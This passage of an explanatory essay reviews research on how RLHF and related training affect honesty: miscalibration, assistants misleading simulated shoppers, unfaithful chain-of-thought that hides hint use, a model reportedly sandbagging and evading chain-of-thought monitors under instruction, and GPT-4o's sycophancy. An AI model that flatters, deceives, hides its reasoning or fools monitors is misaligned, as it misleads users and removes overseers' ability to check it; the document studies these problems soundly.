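The conversational format also contributes. The same paper cites research showing that assistants are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when it comes from a user.

Another way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask it the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. In the preprint *The Alignment Tax*, independent researcher Liu (2026) found that aligned models can give essentially the same answer ten times out of ten, whether it is right or wrong. This happened on 40% of the 790 questions in TruthfulQA, and on those questions the method couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones. The model's probabilities for individual tokens still helped a little. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, these probabilities would identify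 the wrong one about 60% of the time.

Liu followed one model through its training to locate the cause. The share of questions with only one answer was 0% for the base model, 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO, so DPO had the larger effect, though it was still small. In Tülu 3, the share was only 0.5% after DPO and RLVR, so the problem depends heavily on the training recipe. Liu also mentions research in which instruction tuning improved the confidence that models state in words, so post-training can damage one measure of confidence and improve another.

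Poor calibration also affects the Bullshit Index, which treats the model's probabilities as its beliefs both before and after training. If training pushed the four estimates in the earlier example to 0.99, 0.97, 0.05 and 0.02, the same claims (yes, yes, yes, no) would score 0.40 instead of 0.34. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that these probabilities may not fully capture a model's uncertainty. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a further round of fine-tuning, which may repair some of the damage.

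### Rating answers once the consequences are known

Better calibration wouldn't remove the reward for telling customers what they want to hear. *RLHS*, the paper that supplied the shopping assistants, proposes removing it by changing when people give feedback. In ordinary RLHF, customers rate advice by how they expect things to turn out, and the advice influences that expectation. Suppose a suitable purchase is worth 1 to the customer and an unsuitable one −1, and that a product has a 30% chance of being suitable. Buying it is worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4 on average, so the customer would do better to buy nothing. If the assistant persuades the customer that the chance is 90%, the purchase seems worth 0.8, and the assistant gets a good rating.

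In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), another model simulates what happens after the purchase without seeing the conversation, and the evaluator rates the advice only after learning the simulated outcome. The average outcome of that purchase is −0.4 however persuasive the assistant was, so exaggerating no longer earns it a better rating. The simulation may be wrong, but nothing the assistant tells the customer can bias it in the assistant's favour.

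Liang and colleagues measured each customer's benefit on a scale like the one in this example. Buying nothing scored 0, buying an unsuitable product scored −1, and buying a suitable one scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. After PPO with immediate feedback, Llama 2 7B received near-perfect ratings from its simulated customers, but their average benefit was −0.71, far worse than buying nothing. With hindsight feedback instead, the ratings were lower but the average benefit was 0.18. It was still 0.12 when the assistant's own, much smaller model simulated the outcomes.

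They then tried two versions of Llama 3 8B, one trained with each kind of feedback, on 200 people. Participants got answers about products, decided whether to buy, and rated the assistant from 1 to 5. They rated it again after buyers had learned whether their product met the requirement.

| Feedback in training | First rating | Rating after the outcome | Benefit | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
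| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People initially rated the two assistants almost the same, so they couldn't tell the misleading one from the more honest one until they knew the outcome. This is arguably the best evidence in either paper for the critics' mechanism, because it shows that people's immediate approval can fail to reflect a large difference in honesty. However, simulated feedback produced that difference.

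Training with hindsight also helped beyond shopping. On a set of tests for false or unsupported statements, average accuracy was 44% for the original Llama 3 8B, 43% after training with immediate feedback and 50% after training with hindsight. Immediate feedback lowered accuracy only slightly on these tests, although it had a large effect in the shop.

The method works best when consequences come quickly and are easy to judge. In the shop, the simulation only has to establish whether a product has a feature. For advice about a career or an illness, the important consequences may be years away, and the paper's own mathematics shows why that matters. If the evaluator sees the first N steps of what follows, the error in comparing two assistants can be as large as

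γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

where γ, a number below 1, sets how much each later step counts relative to the one before. With γ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, total benefit can range from 0 to 10. The error can be as large as 3.1 after ten steps, but no more than about 0.05 after fifty. An evaluator who sees only the early results of slow-acting advice could still reward an assistant for making it sound better than it is.

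## Whether written reasoning shows how an answer was reached

Someone who can't wait to see how advice turns out might check the reasoning behind it instead. Many models now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text helps people check a model only if it is faithful, meaning it reflects what led the model to its answer. Critics argue that RLHF works against faithfulness because annotators can reward only what they see.

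Researchers have studied faithfulness closely, but mostly in models trained with RLVR, where a program checks the final answer. Much of the evidence people cite against RLHF therefore comes from models trained with a different method.

### Planting hints and altering steps

Suppose three pens cost £2, and a researcher asks a model what 12 pens cost. The model reasons that 12 pens make four groups of three, so they cost £8. The researcher asks again and adds that a professor guessed £6. If the model now answers £6, the hint probably caused the change. Reasoning that presents a calculation ending in £6 without mentioning the professor is unfaithful, however sensible it looks. The disclosure rate is how often the reasoning mentions the hint when the hint changed the answer.

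The best-known study of this kind is Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, report that models in that study disclosed using a hint 1% to 20% of the time. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, found much higher rates on difficult science questions: 89.4% for Qwen3 8B and 54.3% for a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The rate depends on the model, the kind of hint and what the judges accept as an acknowledgement, so no single figure can describe reasoning models in general.

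A hint test detects only the influences that researchers plant. They can also alter the reasoning itself, for example by deleting the step about four groups or replacing it with a mistake, and see whether the answer changes. The two kinds of test measure different things. Jia and colleagues distinguish three properties of a chain of thought C that links a prompt P to an answer A:

- Sufficiency: H(A | C) is low, so the reasoning leaves little uncertainty about the answer.
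- Completeness: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0, so the prompt provides no further information about the answer once the reasoning is known.
- Necessity: changing C changes A, so the model depends on what it wrote.

Reasoning that doesn't mention the professor is incomplete, because something in the prompt explains the answer better than the reasoning does. The reasoning could still be necessary if the model would have answered differently without it.

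### Two studies with opposite conclusions

In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) planted mistakes in the reasoning of 12 open models. For each of 7,186 problems, OpenAI's o3 wrote an argument with a subtle flaw that led to a particular wrong answer. The researchers placed this argument at the start of the model's reasoning, so the model continued as if it had written the argument itself. In the pen problem, the planted step might be that 12 pens make three groups of three.

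A model passes only if its answer follows from its reasoning both with and without the planted flaw, unless it explains why it changed course. The flaw also has to change either the conclusion of the reasoning or the answer. A model that follows the flawed reasoning to £6 passes, even though £6 is wrong. One that accepts the three groups and then answers £8 without explanation fails, because its answer doesn't follow from its reasoning.

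By this definition, a model also fails if it points out the mistake and returns to £8, since its conclusion and answer are the same as before. That seems too harsh, because a reader would want an open correction. But Han and colleagues report that failures of this kind were less common than unexplained breaks in the reasoning.

About half of all outputs failed. The models passed least often in coding (24%) and mathematics (28%), where a model has to fix any mistake to reach the right answer and often does so silently. They did best on legal questions (70%), which allow more than one defensible line of argument.

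For two families of models, Han and colleagues also compared versions from different stages of training:

| Training | Pass rate, MiMo 7B | Pass rate, Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.3% | 65.9% |
| SFT | 60.1% | 61.4% |
| Reinforcement learning without SFT | 58.7% | not tested |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 46.3% | 50.9% |

SFT roughly preserved faithfulness, and adding RLVR lowered it by 14 points in one family and 10 in the other. Han and colleagues attribute this to the training signals. SFT teaches a model to reproduce a whole argument together with its answer, while RLVR mostly rewards a correct answer in the right format, so the model isn't penalized for correcting an error without saying so.

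Reinforcement learning alone doesn't seem to cause the drop, since MiMo scored almost the same as its base model when trained with reinforcement learning but without SFT. The comparison is also imperfect because the scores come from partly different sets of problems. The test could use only problems on which the model's original conclusion differed from the planted one, which were 42% of problems for the Olmo base model and 73% for the final version.

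Basu and Chakraborty reached the opposite conclusion about reinforcement learning. They took the reasoning of 16 models, deleted one sentence at a time, and gave the rest back to the model with the question. The table shows how often this changed the answer for five of the models:

| Model | Judging film reviews | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 4.8% |
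| Grok 4, reasoning mode | 1.4% | 15.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 39.8% | 91.3% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 88.3% | 87.5% |

The paper calls reasoning "decorative" if it doesn't improve accuracy and its individual steps make little difference. Because o4-mini and the DeepSeek models scored highest, the paper concludes that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks was the strongest predictor of faithfulness in its sample.

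The labels behind this conclusion are doubtful. The DeepSeek models Basu and Chakraborty tested are distilled versions, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning smaller models on R1's outputs rather than by reinforcement learning. xAI hasn't disclosed how it trained Grok's reasoning mode, so they inferred from its behavior that it lacked such training, which is circular. That leaves o4-mini as the clearest example.

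The figures for o4-mini look wrong, however. In the film test, the model could always see the review and only had to answer "positive" or "negative", so a coin toss would have matched its earlier answer half the time. When also given a single sentence of its reasoning, o4-mini repeated that answer 1.6% of the time. The software may have failed to find an answer in many of its replies, and the test may have counted these as changes. Elsewhere in the study, a fault in reading answers had put Claude Opus's score on news classification at 73%, and the score fell to 3.5% after Basu and Chakraborty corrected the fault.

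Low scores are difficult to interpret too. A capable model can classify a film review containing the words "very, very slow" as negative without reasoning, so deleting a sentence of its reasoning doesn't change the answer, even if that sentence gives the correct reason. Basu and Chakraborty reply that if a model had k independent routes to an answer, deleting a step could disrupt at most 1/k of them. A score of 0.1% would then imply at least 1,000 routes, which is implausible. But the review is still in the prompt and can be enough to determine the answer, however few routes there are. When Basu and Chakraborty invented reviews with conflicting cues, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story, three models with supposedly decorative reasoning scored between 28% and 35%.

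A model can also depend on its reasoning as a whole without depending on any one sentence. Kimi K2.5 solved 96% of the mathematics problems with written reasoning and 2% without it, but deleting a single sentence changed its answer only 1.4% of the time.

The two sets of figures, even if sound, don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. Han and colleagues measured whether an answer still followed from reasoning that contained a planted mistake, while Basu and Chakraborty measured how much an answer depended on single sentences. Reinforcement learning could make a model both depend more on its reasoning and be more likely to correct a mistake without saying so. Jia and colleagues found a similar mismatch between measures when they tested two models with hints. The model that disclosed hints more often was affected less when they blocked its access to its own reasoning.

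*RFEval* gives better evidence of what training does, because it compares versions of the same model. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (Zhao, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in models that answer questions about images. As reinforcement learning continued, accuracy rose but the models' reasoning contradicted their answers more often. Basu and Chakraborty themselves cite Han and colleagues' result as evidence that rewarding models only for correct answers encourages unfaithful reasoning.

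### Hidden or never revealed

None of these studies compares a model just before and just after RLHF. The closest is Han and colleagues' comparison of Olmo 3, whose developers ran DPO between SFT and RLVR. The comparison did not include the DPO version, so preference training might account for part of the 10-point drop.

The case against RLHF therefore rests mostly on argument. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out a limitation of both RLHF and RLVR, which is that they score each response separately. If a prompt includes a professor's guess and the model answers that 12 pens cost £6, an annotator can see the guess and the model's calculation. The annotator can't see that the model would have answered £8 without the guess, so the reward can't depend on that difference. Pres and colleagues propose scoring the responses y₁ and y₂ to two related prompts x₁ and x₂ together,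 with a function φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂) that could be 0 when the responses are consistent and −1 when they are not. This would penalise the model for changing its answer when only the professor's guess had changed.

This argument explains why RLHF wouldn't correct unfaithful reasoning, but not why RLHF would cause it. In *RFEval*, base models failed the faithfulness test on 41% and 34% of the problems, before any training as assistants. A model can learn to predict text without its explanations matching its computation, and the people who write that text often leave out their real reasons.

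Training hides reasoning only if it removes something the model would otherwise have written. The drop after RLVR could be an example. For RLHF, the evidence supports only the weaker claim that training doesn't require the model to reveal how it reached its answer.

OpenAI warns in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026) that rewarding reasoning for how it looks can make it less informative. OpenAI aims to avoid doing this, but it disclosed in the post that it had accidentally let the language models that grade responses see the chain of thought during some of the reinforcement learning for its recent models. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research, an outside AI safety organisation, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of whether this had done any damage.

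### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI tracks monitorability, a property related to faithfulness. Its paper *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, which predates Astra, defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict relevant facts about a model's behaviour, such as whether the model is deceiving someone. Reasoning can omit much of what led to an answer and still reveal a plan to cheat.

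That earlier work found that models were usually easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer, and that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not appear to make them meaningfully harder to monitor. But on some tasks that needed little reasoning, the chain of thought became shorter during training and the models became harder to monitor.

In September 2026 OpenAI reported a clearer decline. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It is better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes Astra's model card, which calls the decrease "substantial" and reports it across most output lengths, so shorter answers can't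 fully explain it.

The findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors. Under those instructions, Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without the monitors detecting it, and it sometimes evaded them during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text, which suggests that it may mostly be able to evade monitors on tasks that need little reasoning.

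OpenAI also considers Astra better behaved than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. If the monitors relied partly on the chain of thought, though, they could have missed some of Astra's misbehaviour, making the improvement look larger than it was.

The overview doesn't attribute the decline to RLHF, and the two models may also differ in architecture. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) covers reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing each word. The experts Fortune quoted worried that other companies would take the technique further, until models did all their reasoning without writing any of it down, but they did not claim that it had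 necessarily made Astra harder to monitor.

### Training models to reason more faithfully

If unfaithful reasoning comes from what training rewards and reinforces, developers may be able to reduce it by changing the training. Jia and colleagues kept the rewards the same but changed how the model learns from them. In a language model, each word of the answer can draw directly on the prompt as well as on the reasoning, so training can teach the model to copy a hint without mentioning it. In one version of their method, they blocked the direct route from prompt to answer whenever they updated the model's weights, so the update had to work through the reasoning.

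They tried this and related methods on arithmetic problems with a hint that was right 75% of the time, and on faulty code that a model could get past the tests by storing the expected results in a table. The methods made both shortcuts more visible in the reasoning, and in some settings the models also followed wrong hints less often. A monitor can detect a visible shortcut even if the model still takes it. The models had between 1 and 12 billion parameters, so it isn't clear how well the methods would work at the scale of Astra.

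Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FaithRL*, instead reward reasoning steps that are supported by the documents a question depends on. Their reward for the final answer also discourages guessing. It is

- +y₀ for a correct answer, where y₀ is the share of questions the model got wrong before this training
- 0 for declining to answer a question it could have answered
- −x₀ for a wrong answer, where x₀ is the share it got right before this training

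If a model initially answers 60% of questions correctly and 30% incorrectly, a correct answer adds 0.3 to its reward and a wrong one subtracts 0.6. Guessing then raises the expected reward only when the model is more than two-thirds likely to be right. Compared with earlier RLVR methods, this method reduced false answers by 4.7 points on average and raised correct ones by 1.6. However, Gui and colleagues use "faithful" to mean supported by evidence. A model could cite the right document for an answer it had remembered rather than found there, and its reasoning would still count as faithful.

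Zhao and colleagues added a reward for agreement between the reasoning and the answer. This restored consistency, but training became unstable when they combined the reward with deliberately misleading examples, and the models could revert to shortcuts. Agreement also doesn't show that the reasoning led to the answer, because a model can reach an answer first and then write reasoning to match.

### Reading internal states directly

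Interpretability researchers try to find out what a model is computing without relying on its own account. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a tool called the Jacobian lens, which translates a model's activations into words it may be about to use:

J = the average of ∂h_final / ∂h

word scores = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

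Here h is the list of activations at an intermediate layer, and h_final is the list at the last layer, at the same position in the text or a later one. J describes how small changes in h affect h_final, averaged over many positions in 1,000 texts. W is the part of the model that converts final activations into a score for each word, and norm rescales the activations before that step. The result is a ranked list of words that the activations in h tend to make the model say, now or later.

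When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it output only the count. The lens showed "halfway" and "done" as it counted, as well as "thoughts" and "consciousness". In safety tests, words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" appeared in the lens even when the output didn't express them. So did "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model recognised the test. When the researchers removed those representations, the model sometimes showed malicious tendencies that it hadn't shown before.

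The researchers also compared a base model with its post-trained version. After post-training, reactions such as empathy or concern about safety appeared while the model was still reading the user's message. When the researchers started the post-trained model's reply with words that went against its preferences, the lens showed "BUT". Post-training had evidently added reactions that didn't appear in the text, though this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF.

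The lens is approximate. It mainly finds concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. It also requires access to a model's activations, which outsiders don't have for closed models. The words it produces can also be ambiguous. For example, "manipulation" might mean that the model is planning to manipulate someone or has detected someone else doing so.

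Gurnee and colleagues then used their findings to design a form of training. They taught a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. The model also behaved better in the same situations when nobody interrupted it, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. After training, words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens, and removing those representations reversed most of the improvement.

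## Whose preferences the reward model learns

A model could explain its reasoning perfectly and still serve preferences that most people don't share. Critics who say that RLHF produces such models often treat three separate complaints as one: the annotators don't represent the people a model affects, people disagree too much for any single reward to suit them all, and people approve of answers in the moment that they wouldn't want on reflection. Recruiting more varied annotators would fix only the first problem, because a representative group would still disagree and might still like flattery more than is good for them.

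### InstructGPT's annotators

OpenAI hired the 40 or so annotators for InstructGPT through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Ouyang and colleagues say the law prevented them from hiring on demographic criteria. They instead picked candidates who were good at spotting sensitive text, who wrote careful answers to sensitive prompts, and whose rankings agreed with the researchers'. Nineteen of the annotators answered an anonymous survey. About three-quarters of them were under 35, none was 65 or older, and 89% had a degree. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%.

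Other people shaped the data too. The researchers wrote the instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts, about 96% of which were in English. OpenAI had chosen those customers from a waitlist that started with its own employees.

The main evidence against the complaint is that a second group of annotators, who supplied no training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original group, which preferred the largest InstructGPT model 85% of the time. The second group also agreed with one another slightly more often (77.3% of the time, against 72.6% for the original group). So InstructGPT had not simply learned the particular tastes of the 40 original annotators.

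But the new annotators came from the same two companies, although they didn't take the screening test, and they compared InstructGPT with a model that often failed to do what the prompt asked. People from very different backgrounds would probably all prefer the assistant that follows instructions. Only about 11% of the test prompts asked for opinionated content, and fewer than 1% asked for a moral judgement. The result shows that people outside the original group found the model more useful, but it provides little evidence about questions on which people disagree. Ouyang and colleagues call for more work on both those questions and broader groups of users.

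An earlier OpenAI paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people who trained it. Their high ratings show that the model fits their judgements, but not that those judgements capture what matters. Using a second group from the same source reduces this danger but doesn't remove it.

### Opinions in survey answers

For contested questions, the best-known evidence comes from Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research's polls of Americans and gave them to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. For each question, they compared the probability that a model gave to each answer with the share of people who chose it, both in the whole population and in 60 demographic groups. Their score is

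A = the average, over all questions, of 1 − W / (N − 1)

N is the number of possible answers. W, the Wasserstein distance, is the least work needed to turn one set of probabilities into the other, counting both how much probability moves and how many steps it moves along the scale. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

Suppose a question has four answers, from "a great deal" to "not at all", and people choose them 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. If a model always gives the most popular answer, "a great deal", W is 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1, and the score is 0.67. A model that picks answers at random scores higher, at 0.83, because its W is only 0.5.

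The table shows the scores of three OpenAI models for some of the groups. The first is a base model, and the other two were trained on human feedback.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.734 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.763 | 0.705 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.761 | 0.711 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.758 | 0.692 |
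| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.708 |

The base model matched very conservative and very liberal people about equally well. Text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with RLHF, matched both groups worse, but its score fell about twice as much for very conservative people. It also matched richer people better than poorer ones, while the base model did the opposite. More generally, OpenAI's tuned models were closest to liberal, well-educated and wealthy people, while the base models were closest to moderates and people on low incomes.

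Most of the models were about as far from the American public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. All nine matched some groups poorly, including people aged 65 or over, widowed people, Mormons and frequent churchgoers. Human feedback can't be the only cause of the poor match with older people, because the base models matched them poorly too. It may have contributed, since none of the InstructGPT annotators who answered the survey were over 64. Santurkar and colleagues point out that OpenAI has not disclosed who annotated the data for its commercial models.

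text-davinci-003's scores fell partly because its answers lost variety. The model typically put more than 99% of its probability on one answer, and on contentious topics its answers were close to the most common view among liberals and moderates. It expressed approval of Joe Biden over 99% of the time, which no large group of Democrats would do. The measure heavily penalizes this lack of variety, as the invented question shows. It also rewards vagueness, which may be why ada, a small base model, had the highest score of all nine models for every ideological and income group. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model reflects anyone's views. The difference between the scores for liberals and conservatives is more informative, since a loss of variety alone should lower both.

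It is also unclear how much of that difference came from RLHF. Santurkar and colleagues grouped models tuned with supervised learning together with models tuned with reinforcement learning. Text-davinci-002 also already leaned the same way, though less strongly. AI21's tuned model behaved much like a base model, so human feedback doesn't always produce OpenAI's pattern.

When the researchers told the models to answer as a member of a particular group, most models matched that group somewhat better, but the gaps between groups remained. They also warn that a multiple-choice poll of Americans may not predict what a model writes in conversation, and that a perfect match isn't necessarily desirable, since it would include the public's prejudices.

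### What people in different countries prefer

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected feedback from a wider group for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 models in late 2023. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The sample included groups chosen to match the British and American censuses, but everyone spoke English, and the sample leaned towards white, Western and educated people.

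Before the conversations, participants rated how important various qualities were in a model. They largely agreed about factuality, fluency and helpfulness, which averaged between 86 and 89 out of 100. This agreement helps to explain why a second group of annotators could like InstructGPT as much as the first did. Participants disagreed more about whether a model should reflect their own values, and their ratings averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26.

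Afterwards, participants explained their choice of model by rating the same qualities again, and these ratings correlated only weakly with their earlier ones. We would expect this if people approve of answers that lack the qualities they say they want. But Kirk and colleagues suggest that the particular conversation, the models on offer or the design of the task could also explain the weak correlation, so the result is only suggestive.

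*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compared people's preferences with models' answers on a much larger scale. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, totaling 15,000 people. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice or writing help, and chose among four answers to each. One was Llama 3.3's usual answer. The researchers prepared the other three so that two expressed opposing values and one was balanced. For the prompt "I'm struggling with a loss", for example, one answer might offer the comfort of faith while the opposing one says that healing takes time.

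The analysis used two dimensions that account for much of the variation in the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from an emphasis on economic and physical security ("survival") to one on personal autonomy ("self-expression"). In all five countries people clustered around the balanced answers, but a substantial share fell clearly on each side of both dimensions. The 21 models were far more alike. In English, nearly all their scores were on the secular and self-expression side, in a range that covered only 41% of people's scores. This lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards tradition and security.

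The 41% is a rough figure. If the prompts were evenly divided, each person saw only about seven for each dimension, whereas a model's score averaged its answers to all the prompts. Someone choosing at random could easily score some way from the middle, so part of the spread among people is due to chance. People also chose from answers that included strongly traditional ones, while the models had to write their own.

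Another of the study's results avoids this problem and may matter more for RLHF. When the researchers sampled four answers to a prompt in the usual way, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time on average, and a survival answer 30% of the time. Even if annotators were perfectly representative, their choices couldn't reveal their religious preferences if every answer they saw was secular.

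Zhang and colleagues tested this by trying to steer models towards each of the four values with prompts, SFT, DPO and GRPO. None of the methods worked well with PRISM's answers, even though these came from 21 models. The researchers then asked a single model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60% and the share with a survival answer to 53%, and all four methods improved. They used this technique to build the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of answers, which lets other researchers see where people disagree.

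The study first appeared in July 2025, so the gap still existed at least two generations of assistants after the models that Santurkar and colleagues tested, but the study doesn't cover models as recent as GPT-6 Astra. It also covered only finished assistants, so it doesn't show how much of their similarity came from RLHF. Preference training may preserve that similarity whatever its origin, because developers usually take the answers for new comparisons from existing models.

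### Disagreement and error

A reward model does not fully learn even the preferences that annotators express. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) tested a small open reward model on 160,800 of Anthropic's comparisons that its makers had used to train it. In 26% of the pairs, the model gave the higher score to the answer that the annotator had rejected. An earlier version without that training did worse, at 43%, but in 8% of the pairs the earlier version had agreed with the annotator and the trained one did not.

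The researchers also had GPT-4 Turbo judge which answer in each pair was more helpful or harmless. Its choices matched the annotators' on 86% of the pairs that both versions of the reward model got right, but on only 34% of those that both got wrong. Revel and colleagues conclude that ambiguous or noisy entries in the dataset are partly responsible for the errors. When a reward model's choice differs from the annotators', the annotators may therefore have made a mistake.

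Treating disagreement between annotators as error may also override a minority. If one annotator out of ten prefers the religious answer to a grieving user, that choice looks the same as a misclick unless several people judge the same pair or the annotator makes similar choices elsewhere. Most of the comparisons for InstructGPT had only one annotator each. Collecting more judgements of each pair would help separate disagreement from error, but the developer would still need a rule for combining them.

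### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI gave users more influence over the training of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the result was a model that flattered them. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. Besides giving compliments, it validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided this behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

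OpenAI's reinforcement learning combined rewards based on factors such as correctness, safety and whether users liked an answer. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose, for example, that a frank answer scores 0.2 higher than a flattering one on the main reward but 0.6 lower on user feedback. If user feedback makes up 20% of the total, the frank answer scores higher overall by 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.04. At 30%, the flattering answer scores higher by 0.04. A modest change in the weights therefore reverses which answer the model learns to give, even though the individual scores stay the same.

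Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt "slightly off", and OpenAI's release checks did not include a specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction than to the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

The feedback came from the product's own users, though only from those who clicked, and other users then approved of the result, so unrepresentative annotators are not a good explanation here. Both the training signal and the trial measured whether people liked the model at the time, which made the trial poorly suited to catching an error in the signal. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days after the release, blames too much attention to short-term feedback. This makes the episode the clearest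 commercial example of the gap between immediate approval and later judgement, which the shopping experiments with hindsight ratings had shown in simulation.

It is less clear how much RLHF contributed. A thumbs-up rates a single answer instead of comparing two, so the new signal was not RLHF in the strict sense, although it has the same weakness. OpenAI called its account of the causes an early assessment and did not say how much of the change came from the thumbs data. It also said ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes worsened the effects of sycophancy.

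### Llama 4 and the arena voters

The chat-tuned version of Llama 4 that Meta entered in Chatbot Arena that same month raises a similar problem. When Meta launched the models, it advertised a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey, treats that score as a marketing claim. After users complained that the Maverick they could download behaved differently, LMArena, which runs the ranking, published more than 2,000 of the contests, including the prompts, answers and votes. It said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was a custom model "to optimize for human preference".

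The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version dropped from second place to fifth when LMArena adjusted for style, such as length and formatting. The released version ranked 32nd on 12 April, but neighbouring models' scores often differed very little, and the same ranking placed some older models above Anthropic's widely used Claude Sonnet 3.7. The rankings are much better evidence of how much a developer could gain by appealing to the voters' taste than of how useful either version was.

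Meta didn't break an explicit rule. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena allowed customised models and Meta had labelled this one "experimental", although readers couldn't tell from the leaderboard that the results didn't apply to the model they could download. Meta replied that it experiments with all kinds of versions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) lists at least 18 unreleased models in the arena that identified themselves as Meta's. Testing so many gives a developer more chances to learn what voters like and to get a lucky score. LMArena responded by tightening its policy and adding the released version of Maverick to the ranking.

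Arena voters far outnumber InstructGPT's annotators and write their own prompts. But they vote on the answers in front of them and have little reason to check the facts or find out whether the advice works. Outsiders can't tell from the votes whether Meta used RLHF to tune the experimental model. Either way, the result fits the complaint about momentary approval, because voters partly rewarded presentation.

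### How developers have responded

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release checks and treat behavioural problems, including those of personality and deception, as reasons to block a launch even when trial users like the model. It also planned an optional early testing phase and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. These measures address the gap between what people approve of in the moment and what they want on reflection.

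OpenAI proposed to address disagreement between users by giving them more choice. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and the company acknowledged that no single default could suit them all. It promised several default personalities, in addition to the existing custom instructions. This would let a religious user and a secular one receive different answers about grief. It could also make sycophancy worse, because people who enjoy flattery could choose it. Ouyang and colleagues had suggested in 2022 that developers could train models for different groups, but they warned that such models might still affect everybody else, and that someone would have to decide whose preferences to include.

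Another approach is to ask the public what rules a model should follow. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it was exploring ways to bring "democratic feedback" into ChatGPT's default behaviour. PRISM gives some idea of what people would ask for. Kirk and colleagues had all 1,500 participants write instructions for an AI model in their own words, and the most common themes were factuality, professionalism, humanness and harmlessness. Few people would object to any of these, but applying them is difficult. For example, a user who shares a bad business plan may find a blunt reply factual and professional but not very human.

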